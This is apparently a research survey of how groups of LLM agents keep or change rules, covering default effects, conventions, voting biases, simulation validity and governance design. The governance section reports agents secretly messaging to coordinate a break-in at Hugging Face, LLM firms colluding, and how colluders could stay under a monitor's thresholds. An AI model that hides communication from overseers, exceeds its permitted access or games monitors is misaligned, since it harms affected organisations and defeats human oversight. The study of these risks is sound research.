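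Researchers testing the models' own choices also have to account for the order of the options. In the job question, staying always came first when there was a current job. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) tested 59 model versions, partly on choices where any answer was acceptable. The first option was chosen more often than expected in 265 of 711 comparisons, and arbitrary labels made choices uneven in 199 of 363 tests. Researchers therefore have to shuffle the order and the labels as well as swap which option is current.

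Averages can hide this kind of sensitivity. GPT-4o got 39 of 50 reasoning questions right both before and after Satla and Nagaraj relabelled the options, but five of its answers changed from right to wrong and five from wrong to right.

Broader surveys of bias provide little evidence about status-quo bias in particular. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of them. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reused those tests for four biases of judgement, including status-quo bias. In three older models, the wording meant to trigger a bias moved the answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale, but these averages combine all four biases.

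### Pre-filled numbers

The most useful evidence on recent models comes from a test of whether they follow defaults. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, two four-player games. In one, each player takes 0 to 30 tokens from a shared resource. In the other, each contributes 0 to 30 tokens towards a joint target of 60. Every model made a single choice, with no earlier rounds.

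The researchers read the probability that a model gave to each number instead of collecting one answer at a time. They then added a line with a number already filled in and measured

pull = probability of that number when pre-filled − its probability with no default

A pull of 0.5 means that filling in a number made the model 50 percentage points more likely to choose it. These are the averages across models and pre-filled numbers:

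| How the prompt described the number | Pull when taking | Pull when contributing |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, can be changed | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Pre-filled, keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Shown by default, select any number you prefer | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Suggested by the system | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Models sometimes followed a default even when there was no good reason to choose it. The group does best when each player takes about 11.5 tokens, and purely selfish players would settle at about 18.4 each, so 26 is too many by either standard. GPT-5.4 chose 26 with a probability of 27% when the prompt described it as pre-selected, and 88% when the prompt described it as pre-filled.

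The default's pull on each model also depended on the game. With the first wording, its pull on GPT-5.4 averaged 0.63 when taking and 0.04 when contributing. Llama 3.3 showed the opposite pattern, with averages of 0.35 and 0.96.

A group that votes on a catch limit could therefore end up near the old limit only because the ballot form shows it. This effect is still quite different from status-quo bias. The pre-filled number had never been in force as a rule, and a model could reasonably read it as advice, especially when the prompt described it as a suggestion. The researchers also switched off the GPT models' reasoning. The number had less influence when the models could choose only 0, 15 or 30, which suggests that its influence may be weaker still in a vote between keeping a rule and replacing it.

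### Attachment to one's own past choices

An agent may also keep a rule because it proposed the rule or voted for it. In *From Inertia to Objectivity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar tendency, which they call inertia bias, in web searches. They collected 245 cases in which a search had returned clearly irrelevant results, so the right next step was to search again. They gave the model the same results either in a conversation showing that it had made the search itself or as outside information.

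The table shows how often each model correctly decided to search again:

| Model | After its own search | Same results, given from outside |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% | 82% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 62% |
| Qwen3-max | 26% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 25% |

In 91.9% of the cases where a model was right in one condition and wrong in the other, its mistake was to continue its own search. Zhang and colleagues also had 209 cases where continuing was the right decision, and the models did better on these after their own searches. GPT-4.1, for instance, was right 98% of the time after its own search and 86% of the time otherwise. The models were more inclined to continue a search they had made themselves, whether or not continuing made sense.

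Besides attachment, another possible reason is that the model is just continuing a familiar sequence, since opening a page is the usual next step after a search in records of web searches. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of authorship. A model tended to stick with an earlier answer when the answer was presented as its own. When the researchers attributed the answer to another model of similar size, the tendency disappeared. The model then changed its answer 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when it could not see the earlier answer.

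If this carries over to lawmaking, agents should defend laws they wrote more than laws the researcher gave them. That would help explain why agents keep their own amendments, but not why they keep a founding constitution that none of them wrote. The o1-mini agent that kept rereading its own reasons for avoiding sanctions is consistent with this, though it also had a good financial reason to avoid them.

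Not every model has this tendency. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to judge its searches more objectively, and it decided correctly 67% of the time after its own searches and 69% otherwise.

### Habits formed early, or there from the start

Groups may also keep their rules because their behaviour settles in the first few rounds and then stops responding to events. In *Learning to Behave*, Bojja and E (2026) had two Gemini 2.5 agents compete under five systems of governance in a repeated market game where one firm moves first and the other responds. They write that the agents' behaviour "locks in early and persists". Stating norms without enforcing them had little effect, but adding occasional penalties brought some improvement.

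The researchers imposed the systems, so the study is about how agents behave under rules rather than how they choose rules. The agents' behaviour may have stayed steady because the first rounds shaped everything that followed, or because the agents arrived with a fixed way of playing that no early event would have changed.

A second study, *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, suggests that agents have a fixed way of playing. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each and ten rounds to collect 120 units in a shared pool. Each agent could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units per round. If the pool missed the target, all six lost their remaining units with probability *p*.

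If the agents split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each can expect to keep (1 − *p*) × 40. The group therefore gains from reaching the target only when *p* is above 0.5. At *p* = 0, an agent that contributes gives up units and gains nothing.

Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every level of risk above zero. When there was no risk, three of those four still contributed 18 to 21 units on average, while GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing. The fifth model, Grok 4.20, contributed 37 units at zero risk. Each game started afresh, so the agents had not carried over a habit from earlier games with a higher risk.

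When Huynh and colleagues asked in separate calls which strategy had the higher payoff, three models mostly answered correctly and changed their answer with the risk. They still contributed the same amount, so ignorance does not explain their behavior well. The original instructions stated no goal. When the researchers added that only the agent's own payoff mattered, contributions at zero risk fell to almost nothing for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but both still contributed about 20 units when the risk was only 10%.

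The agents did respond to one another. When Huynh and colleagues paired four of the models with scripted partners that each gave a fixed amount, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in how much a model contributed. The level of risk explained at most 5%, even including any effect that depended on the type of partner.

An agent that responds more to its partners' behavior than to the stakes can keep obeying an outdated rule as long as the others do. In *Internal vs. External*, the groups with imposed rules kept contributing at a loss. They may have been attached to the rule or following an instruction, but a model that tends to contribute its share anyway would have behaved in much the same way.

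### Conventions, and how few agents can overturn them

A group can also keep a practice because a member who changes it alone does worse. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) uses a naming game to study this. In each step, the software picks two agents from a population of 24, and each agent chooses a name from a list of letters. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five interactions and doesn't know that it belongs to a larger population.

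All four models tested arrived at a single name for the whole population, and then kept it indefinitely. This needs no preference for the old name. If a share *m* of an agent's partners use a new name, the expected payoffs are

new name: 100*m* − 50(1 − *m*) = 150*m* − 50

old name: 100(1 − *m*) − 50*m* = 100 − 150*m*

The new name earns an agent more points only when *m* is above one half, so an agent that cares only about points should keep the old name until most of its partners have changed.

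Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents that always used the other name. The share needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% (about one agent in 48) to 67% (16 in 24). Comparable experiments with people point to about 25%. In most populations, then, agents abandoned the old convention before half of their partners had switched. The agents' short memories and quick reactions are a likely reason. Early in the game, they almost always repeated a name that had just worked and dropped one that had just failed.

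The researchers started populations on each of the two names, which separates the effect of a name from the effect of being first. Some names took a much larger committed group to overturn than others. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker name even without any committed agents, so the starting convention made no lasting difference. How long a group keeps a rule may therefore depend on the rule itself rather than on which rule the group started with.

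On their first move, the Llama 3.1 agents chose the letters Q and M about equally often, but their populations still favoured M. Testing the agents one by one would therefore not have revealed the bias, which appeared once agents had some past interactions to respond to. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45% of the time. Asymmetries like this add up as agents meet others with more experience of the favoured letter.

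These were older models choosing arbitrary letters. A group that votes can avoid much of the problem because everyone changes at once, but it faces another kind of conformity. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as job candidates or investments. The facts that all four agents knew favored the wrong option, and the facts that only one agent knew favored the right one. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models.

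Conformity may prevent a member who notices that a rule is failing from convincing the others. This favours the current rule only if the group already thinks well of it. In a group that is enthusiastic about reform, conformity would silence whoever spots a flaw in the new proposal.

### A habit of saying yes, or of saying no

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever is proposed, would make a group adopt new rules. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) report what looks like this tendency. They gave four models the speeches from debates on 47 important votes of 2024. When the prompt described the model only as a helpful assistant, the larger Llama and Qwen models each backed 43 of the proposals (91%), the smaller Llama model 46 (98%) and the smaller Qwen model 39 (83%). The real members cast about 77% of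 their votes in favour.

Most of the speeches were favourable too, so they could have persuaded the models. To test this, Kreutner and colleagues had a model rewrite each speech to argue the opposite. The larger Llama model then backed 32 proposals instead of 43, and the smaller one 38 instead of 46. The Qwen models did not change their votes. Roughly two-thirds of the speeches now opposed the proposals, so the arguments explain only a small part of the support.

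The rest could still reflect the models' opinions. Kreutner and colleagues attribute it to progressive leanings, because the votes mostly matched those of centre-left and liberal groups. A model can often infer what a policy is about from a speech attacking it, and may support the policy anyway. Asking each model whether parliament should *reject* the proposal would distinguish opinion from a tendency to answer yes, because a model that answers yes to everything would then support both the proposal and its rejection.

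Newer models voting on Swiss referendum proposals did not show the same pattern. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave flagship models the short official summaries of 48 federal votes. In German, six of the eight models with usable results voted yes between 45% and 65% of the time. Mistral Large voted yes on 8 proposals and Grok 4.20 on only 3. GPT-5.4 voted yes on 23 and matched the real outcome in 47 cases, so the real voters passed about half.

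Grok and Mistral rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so Barmettler concludes that they are averse to change. But as on Rehm's ballots, a habit of answering no would produce the same votes. The results in other languages fit a habit somewhat better, because a real preference for existing law should not depend on the ballot's language as much as Mistral's votes did. Mistral voted yes on 17% of proposals in German, 38% in Italian and 82% in Romansh. It refused to answer many of the Romansh questions, but its yes rate would still be about 48% if every refusal counted as a no.

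*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found no general tendency to agree. In English, the models leaned towards "no" even when "no" meant agreement, and in German and Polish they showed no clear pattern. The models tested were from an earlier generation.

The European and Swiss tests differ in too many ways to show what causes the contrast. The European models read whole debates and reasoned before voting, while the Swiss ones saw a summary and answered in one word. Reasoning probably did not produce the European yes votes. When the smaller Qwen model played members of parliament from short biographies, it voted in favour more often without reasoning (95%) than with it (84%). The amount of information may matter. Grok's yes rate in German rose from 6% to 25% when it read the full text with arguments on both sides, although it refused to answer about a quarter of those questions.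 On this evidence, LLM voters have no common leaning towards yes or no, but individual models can lean strongly one way in a particular set-up.

### Ten voters, or one voter ten times

Even without any bias, the approval threshold affects how often a group changes its rules. Suppose each of ten voters has a 60% chance of approving a proposal and they decide independently. If six votes are enough, the proposal passes 63% of the time. If it needs seven, as under a 70% threshold, it passes only 38% of the time, so the group usually keeps its current rules.

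The calculation changes if the voters are copies of one model that all reach the same decision. Either all ten approve or none does, so the proposal passes 60% of the time under both thresholds. The table extends this to less and more popular proposals:

| Each voter's chance of approving | Independent, six votes needed | Independent, seven votes needed | All ten vote as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 1% | 30% |
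| 60% | 63% | 38% | 60% |
| 80% | 97% | 88% | 80% |

A high voting threshold filters out weak proposals and lets most popular ones through, but only when voters decide independently. If they all vote the same way every time, the threshold has no effect. A proposal that each voter would approve only 30% of the time then passes 30% of the time, whereas independent voters would almost always reject it.

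Anthropic found that copies of a model act alike, even when they have many options. In one experiment, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. When a group of agents could each build anything impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, so they lost most of their rewards.

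Real groups fall between voting as a bloc and voting independently, because agents running on the same model can have different roles, memories and interests. A group of Sonnet agents in Rehm's fishery split 3–2 over a law to remove members. If ten agents voted as a bloc half the time and independently the other half, a proposal that each had a 60% chance of supporting would get the seven votes it needed about 49% of the time.

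A group's resistance to change also depends on how similar its voters are. In a group of different models, disagreement can block a proposal that most members support. A group of copies of one model rarely gets stuck this way, but it also has fewer dissenters to stop a bad law.

### Why some groups reject most laws and others approve nearly all

Groups in Rehm's fishery passed about a quarter of the laws they drafted, while agents in the town run by Claude agents voted down at most two of 58 proposals. A fixed habit of voting yes or no probably doesn't explain the difference, because closely related models produced both results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 groups passed 17% of their drafts in the fishery, and the Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents in the town cast 98% of their votes in favour.

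The approval threshold cannot explain the difference either. The fishery required a simple majority and the town required 70%, so the town should have rejected more drafts. If the fishery's five voters decided independently, its 17% passing rate would mean each approved about 30% of drafts. If they always voted the same way, each would have approved 17%. Both figures are far below the town's 98%.

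The proposals differed much more. In the fishery, five agents could each propose a law in the same round, often with several versions of the same catch limit, so a group could adopt the limit it wanted and still reject most drafts. In the town, an administrator checked proposals for duplication, and agents could comment on a draft before the vote. The fishery's laws also ran as code that could fine an agent or remove it from the game, while many of the town's articles were statements of principle that placed no burden on anyone. When the town's agents did vote to impose a serious penalty, expelling two members of the mixed town, those two had been committing crimes for days.

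Competing drafts and the cost of the laws are therefore the most plausible explanations, but no study has varied them while keeping the model and voting procedure the same. The form of the ballot affected votes in Rehm's replays and may add to the difference.

A group whose members vote yes on every proposal will still keep any founding rule that nobody proposes to repeal, so the members who write the proposals decide which rules stay.

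Other groups, such as the GPT-5-mini agents in the simulated town and the GPT-5.4 Nano groups in the fishery, kept their rules because they hardly took part in lawmaking. Those rules needed no support to stay in place, so "a preference for the status quo" would describe these cases poorly.

### No study has randomised the starting institution

No LLM study found so far has randomly assigned groups to start under one of two institutions and then given them all the same way to change it. The agents in the sanctions experiment had no assigned institution. The fishery groups with lawmaking all started without laws, and the five towns shared one constitution. *Internal vs. External* gave different groups different constitutions, but the groups with imposed rules could not amend them.

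The naming game comes closest, because Ashery and colleagues started populations on each of the two names. But a name is a convention between pairs of agents. The agents don't vote on it, and the only penalty for a mismatch is lost points.

Institutional inertia has been observed among LLM agents, as with the managers who won every later election in groups that used a single model. Status-quo bias in their choice of institutions has not been established. The experiments with defaults and past choices make it plausible, but they tested models one at a time, and the naming game shows that a group can develop a preference its members did not start with.

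## How far can these experiments be trusted?

How far these experiments can be trusted depends on what we want them to predict. A political scientist may want to use LLM agents as cheap stand-ins for people, while a company that deploys agents wants to know what those agents will do. Llama agents that choose sanctions from the first round are a poor model of people, who moved towards sanctions over many rounds, but the result is still useful to a company deploying Llama agents. Conversely, a model whose training data described an experiment may reproduce the human averages and still behave unpredictably in a task that nobody has written about.

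### An audit of 576 simulations

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, audited simulations that make claims about human society. The September 2026 version covers 576 studies in 350 papers, published between December 2022 and May 2026. It applies six criteria. The table gives the share of studies that met each one, leaving out studies that did not report enough to judge:

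| Criterion | What it requires | All studies | Public goods and common-pool games | Emergence of norms, institutions and culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to figures supplied by the researcher | 92.6% | 96.4% | 88.9% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from round to round | 83.5% | 95.5% | 81.0% |
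| Minimal control | Instructions do not steer agents towards the result | 46.7% | 57.9% | 60.0% |
| Unawareness | Models cannot work out the purpose | 37.7% | 10.5% | 40.0% |
| Realism | Researchers compare results with human data | 36.1% | 29.6% | 24.0% |

Only 14 studies met all six criteria, and some of the criteria are easy to meet. For example, one assigned role is enough for the Profile criterion, so ten copies of a model with different job titles would meet it.

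Zhou and colleagues say their criteria do not apply to research on how a particular group of machines behaves. So a fishery study can be good evidence about its agents even if it never compares them with people. Steering and recognition are still problems whether a study is used as evidence about people or about agents, because deployed agents won't receive the experimenter's hints.

The audit's finding that 50.6% of prompts constrained the outcome is weaker than it sounds. Six models read each study's instructions and judged whether anything in them could push agents towards the behaviour under study. Only five reruns tested whether removing the suspect sentences changed the results. The models also disagreed widely, with GPT-5.6 Terra flagging 72% of studies and Gemini 3.7 Flash 27%. Their agreement with human judges averaged 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models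 often objected to personality traits that the human judges considered legitimate.

The reruns are better evidence. In a simulation of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share who believed the news by the end fell from 56% to 33%. In a game of telephone, messages degraded faster when the prompt no longer told agents to be as accurate as possible. Agents also followed the majority less when they had to learn its opinion through conversation. In another experiment, on how social networks grow, the original pattern remained. Zhou and colleagues write that such effects often vanish or reverse, but most of the effects in these reruns shrank. The reruns used old models, such as GPT-3.5, and none involved choosing an institution.

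### Agents that know the experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested whether models can recognise a study from its instructions. They asked six recent models what each study was simulating and what result to expect, and the models were right in 65.2% of cases. The figure was 91% for public goods and common-pool games, 63% for the emergence of norms and institutions, and 25% for open-ended agent societies, the category closest to the simulated towns. Agents are therefore most likely to recognise the games that supply most of the evidence on institution choice.

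The 2006 sanctions experiment is famous, so a model may choose sanctions because it has read about the result. That choice would look the same as one made by weighing up the two institutions. In a real team, with no published answer to recall, the model may choose differently.

One of the reruns suggests that recognition can change behaviour. Agents decided whether to treat each other as friends or enemies, and often cited the theory that the enemy of my enemy is my friend in their reasoning. The share of groups that fitted the theory fell from 61% to 34% after a redesign that hid the experiment's purpose. But the redesign also removed information about who was whose enemy, which some agents may have needed to fit the theory.

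A model that recognises a game isn't necessarily reproducing the game's known result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) make this point about their naming game in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. Textbooks don't specify which letter should win. A model following the textbook would also keep a convention once everyone shared it, yet some Llama 3.1 populations dropped theirs without outside pressure.

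That defence is weaker for sanctions, because the literature does identify a best option. In informal tests in early 2024, Flint Ashery and colleagues found that most models gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices in the ultimatum game, another famous experiment.

The 2025 sanctions results are mixed evidence on whether agents copy the published human result. The o1-mini agents mostly avoided sanctions, so they can't have been copying it. Llama agents nearly always chose sanctions, even when punishment did much less damage. They may have been recalling the human result or just favoring whichever option sounds cooperative. A sharper test would keep the familiar wording but change the payoffs until agents clearly lost money by choosing sanctions. Agents that work out the payoffs should then leave the institution with sanctions, while agents that recall the published result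 should stay.

### Group loyalty or imitation?

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, used a similar reversal to explain a different group effect. Earlier studies had found that LLM agents favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary, which looks like a sense of identity. In Chen's experiment, eight agents in two groups with names such as Blue and Gold divided points over ten rounds. Each agent then divided ten more points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and Chen measured favouritism as the difference between the two amounts.

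When agents could keep nothing for themselves, as in the earlier studies, the group name alone produced strong favouritism. Among the twelve models with a large effect, the median effect was about 6 points, and it fell to about 2 once agents could keep points. Much of the original finding therefore came from agents dividing points they could not have kept.

Chen then replaced the ten rounds with invented histories. GPT-5.6 Terra agents favoured their own group by 9.0 points after seeing each group favour itself, and by 0.2 points after seeing everyone split evenly. After seeing their own group favour the other one, they favoured the other group by 9.0 points. All 18 models in the study favoured the other group in this condition. An agent reciting the theory of group bias would not have done that, and imitation explains the results better than loyalty does.

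GPT-6 Astra split evenly in 590 of 592 replies during live play, so it seemed free of favouritism. But it had opened every live game with an even split, so it had never seen anything else. When given an invented history of groups favouring themselves, it favoured its own group by 5.6 points.

Groups that keep their first rule may be doing something similar. Researchers could test this by giving agents an invented history in which members regularly vote to replace their rules, then holding a real vote. Chen's result on costs is also a reason for caution about votes that cost the voter nothing, such as those in which models approved clauses for an imaginary nation.

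### The same agents under different rules

A result may also belong to the procedure more than to the agents. In *Artificial Institutions*, Maxim Chupilkin set up a market with four buyers and four sellers, each able to trade one unit per period. The buyers valued a unit at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades, with a total gain of

(100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120

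Only the trading rules changed. In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price and the software matches them. In posted markets, one side names prices and the other accepts or passes. In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time and can accept a standing offer or make their own. In bilateral bargaining, the software pairs buyers and sellers at random. The table shows the share of the possible gain that each model achieved, averaged over ten markets of five periods:

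| Trading rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% | 71.5% |
| Sellers post prices | 68.2% | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| Buyers post prices | 68.0% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% | 66.2% |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% | 56.4% |

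Gemini was the best model in the call market and the worst in the double auction. The rules also changed who benefited. Buyers received 84% of the gains when sellers posted prices and 14% when buyers did, because whichever side named the price tended to offer generous terms.

The same could be true of lawmaking, since many drafts in the fishery may have been rejected because they competed with one another. Ranking models by their willingness to change rules therefore requires testing them under at least two voting procedures.

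### Small changes to the prompt

The wording of a prompt can affect results as much as the rules do. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) simulated how opinions spread among 20 Llama 2 agents and compared the results with a standard mathematical model. In one prompt, they asked whether a post's position was 1, with −1 as the alternative. When they asked instead whether it was 1 or −1, the share of agents on the wrong side rose from 11.8% to 44.0% in one network but by only 3 percentage points in another.

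Later models can also be sensitive to wording. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, asked eight models to split an amount with a stranger. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away much more when the prompt used "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split under every wording. In Chen's study, rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect of history for GPT-4.1 mini, but the effect remained under all four wordings in the nine stronger models.

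*ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) rebuilt the naming game with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The original instructions ask the model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer, and with them 7 of 20 populations settled on the letter M. When the prompt addressed the model as the player, all 20 settled on M, about three times faster. Someone rebuilding the experiment could easily make this change by mistake. Under six other variations, such as listing memories in a different order, between 6 and 11 of 20 populations settled on M, and the differences from the original could be due to chance.

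Published papers often leave such details open. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 simulations and found that the papers did not fully specify 77% of the items on how the software builds prompts and reads answers. One person did all the scoring, so the figure is approximate. By their count, rebuilding *Artificial Leviathan* would require guessing at 28 points, and rebuilding *Cooperate or Collapse* would require guessing at 20.

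Prompt sensitivity damages claims about people more than claims about deployed AI agents, because no prompt wording corresponds to being human. A company can test the exact instructions its agents will receive, although it needs to repeat the test whenever it edits them.

### Few runs, short games and old models

Many of the experiments on institution choice have five runs or fewer per condition. If none of five groups repeals its founding rule, the true rate of repeal could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate all five would keep the rule about 5% of the time. With 20 groups, the limit falls to 14%. The limit depends on the number of groups, however many model calls each group makes. Chen's study involved 3.3 million model calls, but each comparison rests on four to eight groups.

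Most groups also consist of copies of one model, whereas a real team may mix several. The games are short too, at 15 rounds for sanctions and 12 for the fishery. Chen found that the effect of shared history peaked after two rounds in some models but was still growing after ten to twenty in others, including GPT-5.2 and o3. In a short game, researchers could miss a habit that takes longer to form, or mistake early enthusiasm for a rule for lasting support.

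Findings about particular models also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Terra strongly favoured its own group in live play, but GPT-6 Astra, a later model from the same company, did not. Findings that follow from the voting rule, such as the effect of split votes on manager elections, should last longer.

### What these experiments do well

LLM experiments are cheap enough to repeat hundreds of times, so researchers who use small samples could often have used larger ones. Chen, for example, ran about 4,400 groups. It is also much easier than with human subjects to change one rule and hold everything else fixed, as Chupilkin did with his market.

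Some experimental designs are impossible with people, because a person who had lived through one version would bring that experience to the next. Chen ran each agent through several alternative futures after the same ten rounds, and in each future the agent had no memory of the others. A researcher could likewise copy a simulated town on day ten, lower the approval threshold in one copy and compare the two.

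Full logs let researchers check what happened. Before reporting any result, Chen had a program replay every group from its log and confirm that each prompt had been sent exactly once. Outsiders can also rerun published work. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reran the original fishery experiment. But outsiders can't always repeat an experiment exactly, because companies can change a model without changing its name. None of the 28 papers that Downes and colleagues reviewed recorded the identifier that would reveal such a change. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy.

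### What a convincing study would report

Several proposals would make these studies easier to check. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) suggests first varying whatever is most likely to affect the claim. To test a claim that cooperation is a stable strategy, for example, researchers would change the agents' personas and the description of the game before changing the format of the agents' memories. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) proposes a five-step version, in which the results of these tests determine how broad a claim researchers can make. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) adds requirements on model versions, logs and repeated runs.

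For institution choice, a convincing study would report:

- which institution each group started with, whether the assignment was random, and where each group ended up;
- the full instructions, what agents could see before voting, and how the software treated unreadable answers and missing votes;
- the exact model versions, dates and settings, with at least one open-weight model;
- the result of every run, with the group as the unit of analysis;
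- results under several wordings, option orders and voting procedures;
- whether the models recognised the experiment, and what they chose when the famous answer was the wrong one;
- every proposal, vote and repeal, and how long each rule stayed in force;
- human data from the same game for claims about people, or a trial with the real tools and instructions for claims about deployed agents.

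## How should governance for groups of agents be designed?

Designers should write the first rules themselves, let software enforce the rules it can check, and decide in advance who may change the rules. The evidence is strongest for enforcement and for arrangements that make cheating impossible. There is little evidence on how to review rules, because few studies of LLM agents have tested methods such as giving rules an expiry date.

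### Writing the first rules

A group without rules may organise itself in ways nobody wanted. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests found a hidden way to exchange messages and used it to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Within days they had coordinators, recruiters, separate workstreams and conventions for vetoes. Asaria and colleagues conclude that a large population of agents will become organised anyway, so designers should provide the organisation. That claim is too general, because the agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue never found a rule for sharing it. But the risk that agents will organise badly and the risk that they will fail to organise are both reasons to give them some rules at the start.

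The first rules deserve care because they may last. Nobody has measured how long they last among LLM agents, but the founding text in the simulated towns influenced later laws, such as the rule on testable claims.

A designer can still leave part of the choice to the agents. Tewolde and colleagues decided that a group would have a contract, and the agents drafted and chose its terms. The drawback is that the agents can choose only within the form the designer gives them. A designer who can't decide between two sets of starting rules could give each set to half of the groups, then compare the results and what the groups later change.

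### Stating a rule or enforcing it

The best evidence for enforcement comes from a simulated market with two firms and two products. Each firm is an LLM agent that decides every round how much of each product to make, and prices fall as total output rises. The firms can collude without communicating if each specialises in a different product.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, ran this market with no rule, with a written ban on collusion in the agents' prompts, and with a governance graph. A governance graph is a published list of the standings an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. Here the standings include active, warning, fined and suspended. The system works like this:

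1. A monitoring program, the Oracle, reads the public record of quantities and market shares. It uses fixed thresholds and no LLM. If each firm has concentrated on one product for long enough, for example, it opens a case.
2. A published set of rules matches the case to the firm's present standing and selects a move. An active firm first gets a warning, which costs it nothing.
3. A second program, the Controller, checks that the graph permits the move and carries it out. A fined firm loses 35% of its profit for the round, rising to 75% and then 100% if it continues, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm can't produce anything for a fixed number of rounds.
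4. The Controller records the evidence and the move in a log that nobody can alter. Both firms see a notice before they next choose their quantities.
5. Firms can recover their standing. Warnings and suspensions expire, and two rounds of healthier competition earn a credit that lowers a fine.

Each condition had 90 runs, spread over six pairings of three models:

| | No rule | Written ban | Governance graph |
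|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The graph lowered the average score in all six pairings. The written ban lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok 4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 mini.

In theory, penalties deter a selfish firm when

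*p* × *S* ≥ extra profit from colluding

where *p* is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty and *S* is what the penalty costs. If colluding brings in an extra 300 and the penalty costs 1,000, the Oracle has to catch at least 30% of it. The threat alone did not stop these firms. The Controller imposed 427 fines, almost five per run, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs.

One weakness of this result is that the collusion score uses the same measures of concentration and specialisation that the Oracle monitors. A firm that learned to stay below the thresholds would look competitive even if it kept prices high. Profits fell by 16%, but part of that is fines. Total output and prices would be a better test. Suspension is an odd remedy in a market of two, since it gives the other firm a temporary monopoly, but the Controller used it only 12 times.

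One earlier study seems to contradict the finding on written rules. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) gave simulated politicians a charter in their prompts, and their index of power-seeking fell from 1.85 to 0.92. Adding an AI mediator to the debates lowered it to 0.45. However, the index counts power-seeking language in speeches, bills and media reports, whereas the market study measured what the firms produced. A charter that tells agents to put public welfare first can change their language without changing their actions.

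Enforcement also depends on being able to check agents' reports. In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) simulated simple programmed agents that could profit from false reports. Auditing 10% of the reports raised the group's accuracy from 27% to 54%. When audits could not distinguish false reports from true ones, penalties had no effect, whatever their size. When Han gave Llama and Mistral models the same choice, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions.

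Some agents also have no memory of earlier sessions, so they cannot learn from a fine. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposed set of rules for knowledge bases that agents edit together, therefore combines deterrence with containment. Suspending an agent's privileges limits the damage it can do whether or not it learns. The rules also notify the agent's operator, who can pause and repair it.

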